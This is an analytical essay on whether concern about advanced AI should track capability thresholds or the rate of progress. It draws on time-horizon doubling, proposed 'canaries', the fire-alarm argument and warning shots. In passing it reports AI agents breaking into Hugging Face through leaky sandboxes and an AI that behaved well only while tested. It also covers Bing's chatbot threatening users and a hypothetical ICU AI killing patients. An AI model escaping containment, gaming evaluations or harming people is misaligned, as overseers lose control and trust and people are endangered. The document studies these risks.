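# Whether concern about advanced AI should rest on capability thresholds or on the rate of progress

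## What does it mean to base concern on a threshold or on a rate?

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how worried to be about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and part of the disagreement is about which evidence should count. Some people watch for a capability threshold, a named ability that they think calls for concern or action once an AI system has it. Others watch the rate of progress, meaning how fast measured AI abilities improve. Similarly, people who live beside a river might leave when the water reaches a painted mark on the bridge, or start packing because it has risen a foot an hour since breakfast.

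The threshold that keeps coming up in this debate is practical autonomy, the ability to carry out long, open-ended projects in the real world and recover from errors without a person steering. Unlike an apprentice who stops for instructions after every cut, a builder with practical autonomy can find rotten joists while renovating a kitchen, reorder the timber and finish the room. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the top level, observer. Practical autonomy sits near the observer end, but it also requires the project to succeed, since anybody can leave a bad system running unsupervised.

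Noah Smith, an economics writer, stated the threshold view bluntly in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only learned from text and produced text, and only when a person prompted them. One left running all day would probably just produce more text. Smith allowed that some autonomous AI with many functions might one day end humanity, so his concern depended on an ability that LLMs lacked. Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he had failed to consider that code is a language too, and that models could now write software from start to finish with little human help. This made him more afraid of catastrophe, mostly because a terrorist might use such a system to design and release viruses. A further threshold, an AI that runs its own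 mines, chip factories and robots, still looked some way off to him.

George Rosenfeld, who works on catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reasons from the rate. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, written to friends and family in April 2026, he conceded that AI had not transformed the world, had not automated many jobs and was not yet much use in his own work. He was alarmed by the trend, and by how AI kept exceeding his more conservative predictions, rather than by any single ability. Someone reasoning as Smith did in 2023 could have found the same concessions reassuring.

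As of December 2026, the debate is about agents rather than chatbots. Leading AI systems now take a goal, use software tools and keep going over many steps. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by March agents had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a compiler, work that would have taken people weeks or months. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary"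 for dangerously advanced AI, which is a question about a capability threshold.

### Three questions inside "concern"

When people say whether AI worries them, they are answering three questions at once: when a given capability will arrive, how likely serious harm is if it does, and whether anyone should act now. The first question requires a forecast about the technology, and the second requires a forecast about its effects on people. The third requires a decision, so it also depends on the downsides of acting and whether the action would work.

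Forecasters answer the first two with a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Before a fair die lands, a sensible credence in a six is one in six. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates AI risk with a die whose faces are only partly known. One face carries a star, and three more may or may not carry one. You should be one-in-six confident that a star will come up, but one could come up on as many as four of the six faces. The gap between those fractions comes from ignorance about the die, and CSET holds that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk. So two people who both say "5%" may mean different things, because one has reasons for that figure while the other has no idea and doesn't like to say zero.

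Two people can closely agree on when AI will surpass humans and still disagree greatly about how much harm it will do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an exercise from April and May 2023 in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly on world events. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. For existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse without recovery, the final medians were 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants.

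If an AI catastrophe needs such a powerful AI first, dividing the chance of catastrophe by the chance of arrival gives the chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives. That chance is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, roughly 170 times as high, although the groups differ by only two percentage points on arrival. These figures come from group medians, so they don't describe any particular participant. The organisers picked only 11 people a side, and picked them because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common the pattern is. An earlier tournament had a similar split, though. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were gloomier than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion moved neither side much.

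The agreement about "when" also depends on which ability is meant. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same people when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. People who say "powerful AI by 2100" and "not for four centuries" may therefore hold the same view if they have different abilities in mind, which is a good reason to define a threshold precisely before arguing over its date.

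*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing experts' arguments, finds that disputes over existential risk from AI are mostly about causes and predictions, and hardly at all about which outcomes would be desirable.

A low credence in harm doesn't settle the third question either. One of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 48 million expected deaths and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. Any safeguard justified at 1% is also justified at 25%, so the sceptic is right about modest safeguards. But a more drastic measure, such as a halt to AI development, might seem justified at 25% and not at 1%.

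One can also take the danger seriously and still advise waiting. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, called it extremely risky to build superintelligent systems before researchers make progress on keeping them to human aims. It nonetheless urged policymakers to focus mostly on more immediate AI harms, because general intelligence seemed remote and there was "still plenty of time". As evidence, it cited the poor performance of AI agents, which it judged in July 2025 to be nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Nine months later, Rosenfeld wrote that developers were using agents to speed up AI development itself. Advice to wait can therefore become outdated even if no one changes their mind about the danger.

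People who disagree about timing can still agree on a policy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. Ajeya Cotra saw a good chance of a transition within a few years, much of it inside AI companies and out of public view. Narayanan doubted that future risks could justify restricting openly released models now. Yet both favoured making AI companies reveal how they use their systems internally, which would be far less burdensome than restricting open models and would help to show which of the two is right about timing.

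### Steady growth on a logarithmic scale

Anyone who argues from the rate of progress needs a quantity to track. The usual starting point is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. The most quoted figure in this debate, the time horizon, is based on such tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports it as the length of task, in human expert working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length doesn't depend on how fast the AI works, just as a three-hour walking trail is still a three-hour trail if a cyclist finishes it in forty minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the number as the length of time an AI can act on its own. It measures how hard the tasks are, and most of them come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

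The other number is the doubling time, which is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. Savings at 7% interest have a doubling time of about ten years. If a time horizon starts at *L* hours and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it stands at *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. METR's long-run estimate of *d*, for systems released between 2019 and 2025, was about seven months. Starting from one hour and holding to that pace for four years gives these figures:

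| Time elapsed | Time horizon | Gain over the past year | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 7.5 hours | 3.4 |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 25 hours | 5.1 |
| 4 years | 116 hours | 81 hours | 6.9 |

The first year adds a couple of hours and the fourth adds two working weeks, although the process has not changed. On an ordinary graph, the second column stays nearly flat and then rises steeply, and a viewer may well conclude that something dramatic happened in year four. The last column rises by 1.7 every year. A logarithmic scale in effect plots that last column, because each equal step up the axis represents multiplication by the same amount. Earthquake magnitude works this way, with each additional point meaning ten times the amplitude of shaking. On such a scale, steady doubling appears as a straight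 line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

On this graph, a capability threshold is a horizontal line, and the rate of progress is the slope of the line climbing towards it. If the threshold is 40 hours, or one working week, a horizon that starts at one hour reaches it in 37 months when doubling every seven months, and in 21 months when doubling every four. In the slower case, a year before the crossing, the system can manage tasks of about 12 hours. That is less than a third of the way to the threshold on an ordinary scale, but about two thirds of the way on a logarithmic one. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over which of those fractions should guide concern.

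The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, so a forecaster has to choose which past period to use to estimate it. Cotra calculated forecasts for the end of 2026, starting from a time horizon of about five hours in January. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025, 212 days, gives a horizon of about 16 hours. The doubling time from 2024 onwards, 118 days, gives 43 hours, and the doubling time for 2025 alone, three and a half months, gives 54 hours.

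The line also doesn't have to stay straight. A Brookings commentary illustrates exponential growth with an attempt to fill Lake Michigan by doubling the water added every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing on the lakebed, after 80 there are 40 feet of water, and five years later the lake is full. The commentary calls such pictures misleading because exponential growth in a finite system can't go on forever. That is correct, but it doesn't tell us when the growth will stop. METR points out that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential early on, so small differences in the early data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. METR says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown in time horizons, though it also regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. A forecaster therefore can't work out from the early data whether the ceiling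 lies above or below the threshold that worries them.

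## Why wait for a specific capability before worrying?

If nobody can tell from a graph where the growth will stop, one option is to wait until AI can do something plainly dangerous. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He starts by assuming that AI will develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers selling similar systems at similar prices, the systems improving gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they come up.

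On that assumption, AIs will slowly take over human roles, and Hanson expects them to do harm mostly through those roles, as people do now. Competition already limits that kind of harm. You can leave a bad landlord or employer, and armies deter each other. An AI clever enough to cheat people would face rival AIs, and its intended victims would have AI advisers.

Hanson treats loss of control as a familiar management problem. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but human managers and generals stage coups too, and societies mostly cope. If a runaway system could hurt bystanders, as a car or a nuclear power plant can, its owner can carry liability insurance.

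If all this is right, it makes sense to wait. Engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying how working examples do concrete tasks, and money saved now will buy more analysis later. Early work may also focus on the wrong problems. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it was crazy to build up a research field long before anyone could use it.

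The argument for waiting depends on AI progress not being "lumpy", Hanson's word for progress that comes in a few big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it needs one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% every year and nearly 5% over the next decade. Hanson accepted that this would be a reason to start now. If it needs thousands of small advances instead, it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, and the chance in the next decade is practically zero. He thought AI was more like the second case, because most innovation is. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

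The extreme case of lumpy progress is "foom", in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), Robin Hanson grants that early safety work makes more sense if foom might happen soon. He thought foom was unlikely, and couldn't see why people who agreed with him were still in a hurry to do that work.

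Gradual progress can be fast. If an AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) doubles every few months, its progress is smooth on a logarithmic scale but can still cross a threshold within two or three years. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and his argument depended heavily on that timeline. At 5% interest, money saved for a century grows about 130-fold, while money saved for three years grows by 16%.

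Gradual progress can also end badly. A commenter in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* pointed out that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doesn't expect progress to come in large jumps but still worries about AI coups. Liability insurance is a weak safeguard because it only works if someone is left to claim the loss and someone else can afford to pay. It can't cover extinction, though it might cover an incident such as the one Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

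Hanson's best point is that it's hard to fix a problem before you know what form it will take. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* concedes this but replies that researchers can study small versions of later problems in the lab. One AI had already learned to recognise when it was being tested, behave well during the test, and resume its bad behaviour afterwards. It is better to discover this in a toy system than in a weapons system. Some precautions also need little foresight. Programmers in 1970 couldn't have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have seen that two-digit years would cause trouble.

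Hanson also advised waiting only until there were concrete systems to study, and he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. Agents that break into another company's computers are such systems, and the break-in looks a lot like a sign of trouble. Someone who accepted his argument in 2019 could therefore support serious safety work now without giving up any of its premises.

### Mars, jet engines and canaries

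Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the same case with a comparison people still repeat. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that we hadn't landed on the planet yet, and that policy makers were already diverting resources to "address a phantom".

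*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, comparing worry about superhuman AI with worry about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by repeated refinement, as they did with cars and airliners, and says the discussion is pointless until there is a "semi credible design". In a 2023 version quoted by TechSpot, he used 1930 instead. The later date makes the comparison less reassuring, because Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930 and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later.

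Refining a technology works when people survive the mistakes and learn from them. LeCun says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. That is the point in dispute, and the history of aviation can't settle it because no plane crash could have killed everyone.

Neither comparison gives much help in deciding when to start. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to be more specific in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces in full. He proposed four "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air:

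- an AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager decides to learn to drive and then notices that parallel parking needs work
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant such as Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni chose these capabilities because each requires versatility, which he thought AI lacked. Winning at the board game Go didn't count, because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He agreed with Ng as long as AI had none of these capabilities. Once it gained one, he expected there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do, though he didn't say how long and gave little reason for expecting it.

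In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose canaries that relies less on one person's intuition. Experts list the abilities that AI would need before some major event, then draw arrows from each ability to those it makes possible. A canary is an ability with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck on the way to something important. It should appear before the event because later abilities depend on it.

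They tried this on AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what machine learning lacked, and the two authors drew the arrows themselves. Three candidates emerged:

- **Variable binding:** forming abstract representations whose parts the system can separate and recombine, as algebra does with *x*. They expected this to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory.
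- **Flexible memory:** storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it, which should allow a system to keep learning from new data.
- **Positing unobservables:** using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Etzioni used living canaries as a reason to attend to other things. Cremer and Whittlestone thought some harms might be too great to handle after the fact, so they wanted canaries to give the public early signs and time to debate the technology. They would rather spend slightly too much on watching false canaries than miss a real one. They also admitted that the scheme depends on a delay between the canary and what follows, and that this delay might be very short.

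### Why autonomy, and what it leaves out

Autonomy is the most popular threshold because a system that only answers questions needs a person to do the harm. That person has to want the result, follow the instructions, obtain the materials and avoid being caught, and may give up at any stage. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten compared algorithms to the street punks Batman beats up, who are always working for someone else. An AI with practical autonomy could carry out a harmful project without a human accomplice whom the police could arrest.

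Capable systems also still seem to lack autonomy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) describes AI as already "smart" enough, in a sense, for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but still limited by confusion and a lack of agency, among other things. If intelligence is mostly in place, it is natural to watch for the autonomy to use it.

But a threshold based on autonomy misses any danger in which a person willingly directs the AI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert developing a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. AI abilities have been uneven, far above human level in some fields and well below it in others, so the first large-scale harm might come from a system that is strong in one dangerous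 field and mediocre at nearly everything else. Noah Smith fears a harm of this kind, from a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

I find this reply convincing against a single threshold, but not against thresholds in general, because we can set a separate one for each danger. Cremer and Whittlestone sketched how to do this for election manipulation. People tend to stop chatting once they realise they're talking to a bot, so language ability might be the bottleneck, and progress there would be an early warning sign that someone checking only for autonomy would miss.

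### Which canaries have died?

As of late 2026, some of the seven are clearly out of date, while others are hard to judge even though we can examine current systems.

| Canary | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Substantive conversation | Met. Ordinary chatbots can do this. |
| Formulating learning problems | Partly met. Agents help to develop AI, but people still set many of the goals. |
| Human-level driving | Partly met. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but not everywhere a person could drive. |
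| AI doctor | Partly met. AI can question patients and suggest diagnoses, but hospitals don't leave the whole job to it. |
| Variable binding | Probably met, judging by mathematics. |
| Flexible memory | Unclear. Agents can save notes and reuse them, which may or may not be enough. |
| Positing unobservables | Disputed. Models can discuss numbers and intentions, but LeCun says AI still doesn't understand the physical world well enough. |

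At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report). Those are large exceptions. Cremer and Whittlestone expected mathematical reasoning to depend on variable binding, and MoveTheNeedle.news reported that Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Either AI systems have acquired representations that support variable binding, or they reached advanced mathematics by another route and variable binding was never a bottleneck. The systems' answers alone can't show which. A canary is easier to check if it describes what a system does rather than how the system does it.

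Etzioni's list also raises the more practical question of how many canaries must collapse before people act. He wrote of what would follow if "a canary" collapsed, so one should be enough. The conversation canary collapsed first, around the time ChatGPT became popular in late 2022 and 2023, so by his own rule that was the time to start designing off-switches. Someone who required all four to collapse would still be waiting. Anyone who proposes several thresholds should say in advance how many have to be crossed.

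### Can a threshold prove anyone wrong?

People who favour thresholds often object that vague worry can never be shown wrong. Someone who predicts disaster without naming a trigger can always say that it hasn't happened yet. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that believers talk as though dangerous AI is likely within a decade, but when challenged they retreat to saying that even a small chance deserves study. Etzioni compared that retreat to Pascal's wager, which uses an infinite penalty to justify acting on a tiny probability. The reply to his article was that the probability isn't tiny, and that people insure their houses against less likely events.

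False alarms do cause harm. LeCun says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, interviewed by Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), thinks talk of superintelligence is harmless as science fiction but very harmful once it dominates public debate. Hanson feared that people who heard the warnings too early would ignore them when the problem became acute. These are good reasons to avoid false alarms, but they aren't evidence about whether the danger is real.

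Naming a capability threshold doesn't by itself make a worry about AI testable. "AI will be dangerous once it has practical autonomy" can't be proved wrong if the danger may come at any time afterwards, so the worrier also has to give a period and a probability. Suppose the worrier gives a 20% chance of a serious incident in each year after the threshold, the sceptic gives 1%, and an observer starts out evenly split between them. After one year without a serious incident, the observer should put 45% on the worrier being right, and after five such years about 26%. A serious incident in the first year would instead raise it to 95%. The worrier's forecast can therefore be tested, but years without an incident would weaken it much more slowly than a single incident would weaken the sceptic's.

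Waiting for a specific capability only works if the sceptic agrees beforehand on what would count. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the Hugging Face break-in. He said the agents had done what they were asked and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but almost any escape can be blamed on the sandbox, so a sceptic who relies on that explanation should also say what sort of escape would change their mind. Otherwise, like someone who warns of disaster every year, they hold a view that no event could refute.

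A claim about the rate of progress can be just as easy to refute. Each of Ajeya Cotra's three forecasts is a specific number for the end of 2026, and they can't all be right, although METR's current tasks may be too short to show which are wrong.

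## Would a capability threshold give enough warning?

Oren Etzioni expected "ample time" to prepare after AI crossed one of the thresholds he called canaries. People would have to agree that the threshold had been crossed, start preparing, and finish before a dangerous system arrived. The warning time is the interval between seeing the threshold crossed and facing the danger. People could waste even a long warning time arguing about whether anything had happened, and according to the best-known argument about AI thresholds, they will.

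### Smoke without an alarm

The argument starts from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

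If three people each behaved like the lone students, at least one of them would report the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, applied this in 2017 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. In his view the students had plenty of evidence, since most fire alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire. But the first person to stand up risks looking frightened, so everyone tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. An alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though they have learned very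 little about whether there is a fire.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce warning signs but never a clear signal that AGI was close. The first impressive feats that AI manages tend to be the ones that turn out easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned a little about progress towards AGI, but they mainly learned that a computer could win at chess without general intelligence. Sceptics can say the same of any later feat, and will sometimes be right. Yudkowsky guessed that shortly before AGI arrived, critics would still be objecting that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now can, and critics object that AI lacks other abilities.

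Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that experts rarely see a big development coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. In Yudkowsky's view, a problem you can't solve feels equally distant whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else estimates it from their own knowledge.

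The anecdote is less reliable than it sounds, because *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Wright's estimate as a thousand years. The page adds that about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* predicted that flying machines were one million to ten million years away.

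These cases come from a list of failures, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. The cases therefore can't show that AGI is close, only that an expert's feeling of distance tells us little. Some experts did see developments coming, however. Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about atomic weapons. He couldn't have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but his warning was useful without a date. Even Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance, which is high for something as dangerous as an atomic bomb.

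The argument is strongest if AGI depends on a missing insight. If that insight has a 5% chance of being found each year, the expected wait is twenty years, even on the day before someone finds it. This is the "lumpy" progress that Robin Hanson thought unlikely. If capability instead doubles steadily, people can measure how far they have come more easily than Wright or Fermi could, though they may still disagree about where the danger starts.

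### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objected in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also went off, but the person sitting among actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go, then left promptly. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarm.

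Grace thinks fire alarms get people out for more ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and bring in an authority who will be annoyed with anyone who stays. The dean wrote the evacuation rule in an office months earlier, so nobody could accuse the dean of panicking.

Without an alarm, concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, and another goes to look. Each person who takes it seriously makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so. One of Grace's examples is damage to the ozone layer, where the concern of a few researchers led to a supportive report from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1976 and then to bans on the chemicals responsible. Another is genetic engineering, where a handful of biologists' worries about certain experiments led to an international conference at Asilomar, although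 other scientists opposed them until the end.

Grace also questioned whether the groups in the smoke experiment were irrational. Three people who all doubt that smoke means fire have more evidence than one. The students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, smog, or in two cases a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. And since the room was never on fire, the experiment can't show how groups behave in real danger. Still, Grace thought that social pressure probably does make people too relaxed about risk overall. With AI, she suspected that by the time everyone acted together, it would be too late.

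Yudkowsky is right that no achievement will make everyone agree by itself, and the nine years of argument since his essay support him. But people can respond without everyone agreeing, so they don't have to choose between acting now and waiting until the end. Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. She advised finding measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting authoritative backing for the precautions that should follow, and publishing how far AI is from meeting the benchmarks. This combines a capability threshold with a promise to act, which only the people who made it have to keep.

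Her gradual escalation is less reassuring because it is slow. Chemists published the first warning about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people don't expect a test result to persuade anybody and hope instead for a "warning shot", an AI failure that does limited harm and frightens people into preventing something worse. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, the appeal is that governments are bad at regulating abstract risks in advance but can respond to a failure that has already happened. The post also cautions that governments may draw the wrong lesson from the failure.

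Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its users. Some people took this as an early sign of AI turning against humans. Others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and it soon became a running joke. Any near miss can be read either way, because by definition nothing terrible happened. Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what evidence would convince them. Naming the event in advance would fix this, and would make the warning shot much more like a threshold.

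Even a disaster that killed many people might not be recognized as a warning about AI. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an international pause on AI, imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that a disaster only warns people who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not they expect one.

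In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to cause a survivable disaster may not make people worry about a stronger one. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a virus, its developer could say that a more intelligent model would have recognised the trick. They also argue that a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. Nobody has ruled out a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19, but as of August 2025 scientists in much of the world could still do research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

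*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event must meet to bring about effective action. It must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it, turn against further AI development as a result, and have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic started with AI's help would be sudden and horrifying, but investigators might never connect it to AI, and governments might well want more AI to fight the next one. Cyberattacks vary in how much impression they make on the public. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours but left little impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House got involved.

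If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being true, all eight would be true only 17% of the time. The real odds are probably better, since some of the conditions tend to occur together. The checklist is also demanding because it comes from people who want to halt the development of more capable general AI. An event that failed to meet two or three of the conditions might still lead to safety rules or mandatory reporting.

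A commenter on Elmore's post thinks accidents are useful for engineers to study in detail, as air-crash investigators do, rather than for persuading people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could study accidents this way. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line. When a model misbehaves, an AI company retrains it until the behaviour is rare, usually without finding the cause.

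The closest thing to a test so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. By the end of that month, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley said of AI developers, "if you break it, you pay for it". But the senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

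So a fairly harmless incident can get politicians' attention quickly. *Warning shots* (2026) likewise argues that this doesn't take a catastrophe, because concern has grown very fast since the start of the year and smaller events can add to it. This is partly one person's impression, but the bill and the hearing fit it. They also fit Gwern's objection, because the senators still disagreed about how to respond ten weeks after the break-in. Months of argument before a response would reduce the warning time.

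### How far below the danger should the threshold be?

Suppose a response takes *R* months from the day somebody sees that the threshold has been crossed. If AI ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) in that time, so the threshold has to be below the dangerous level by at least that factor.

Take a response of 18 months. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's long-run estimate for time horizons, there is room for about 2.6 doublings, and the threshold must be about 6 times below the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 105 days, roughly the pace of 2025, there is room for 5.2 doublings, and it must be about 37 times below. The gap widens quickly for slower responses:

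| Time needed to respond | Gap if ability doubles every 7 months | Gap if ability doubles every 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 37 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | about 1,400 times |

Three years is a plausible estimate for how long legislation takes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024.

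Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. This number is arbitrary, and a real danger might depend on something other than time horizon. A threshold that leaves 18 months to respond would be about 27 hours at the slower doubling time and a little over 4 hours at the faster one. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for January 2026 was about five hours, so on the faster assumption AI should already have crossed the threshold by then, at a level of ability that many people would have found unremarkable.

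A threshold based on the wrong doubling time gives warning too late or too early. If officials set the threshold at 27 hours and ability then doubles every 105 days, they get nine months of warning instead of eighteen. If they set it at 4 hours and ability doubles every seven months, the warning comes three years before the danger, which is eighteen months earlier than necessary and long enough for people to decide it was false.

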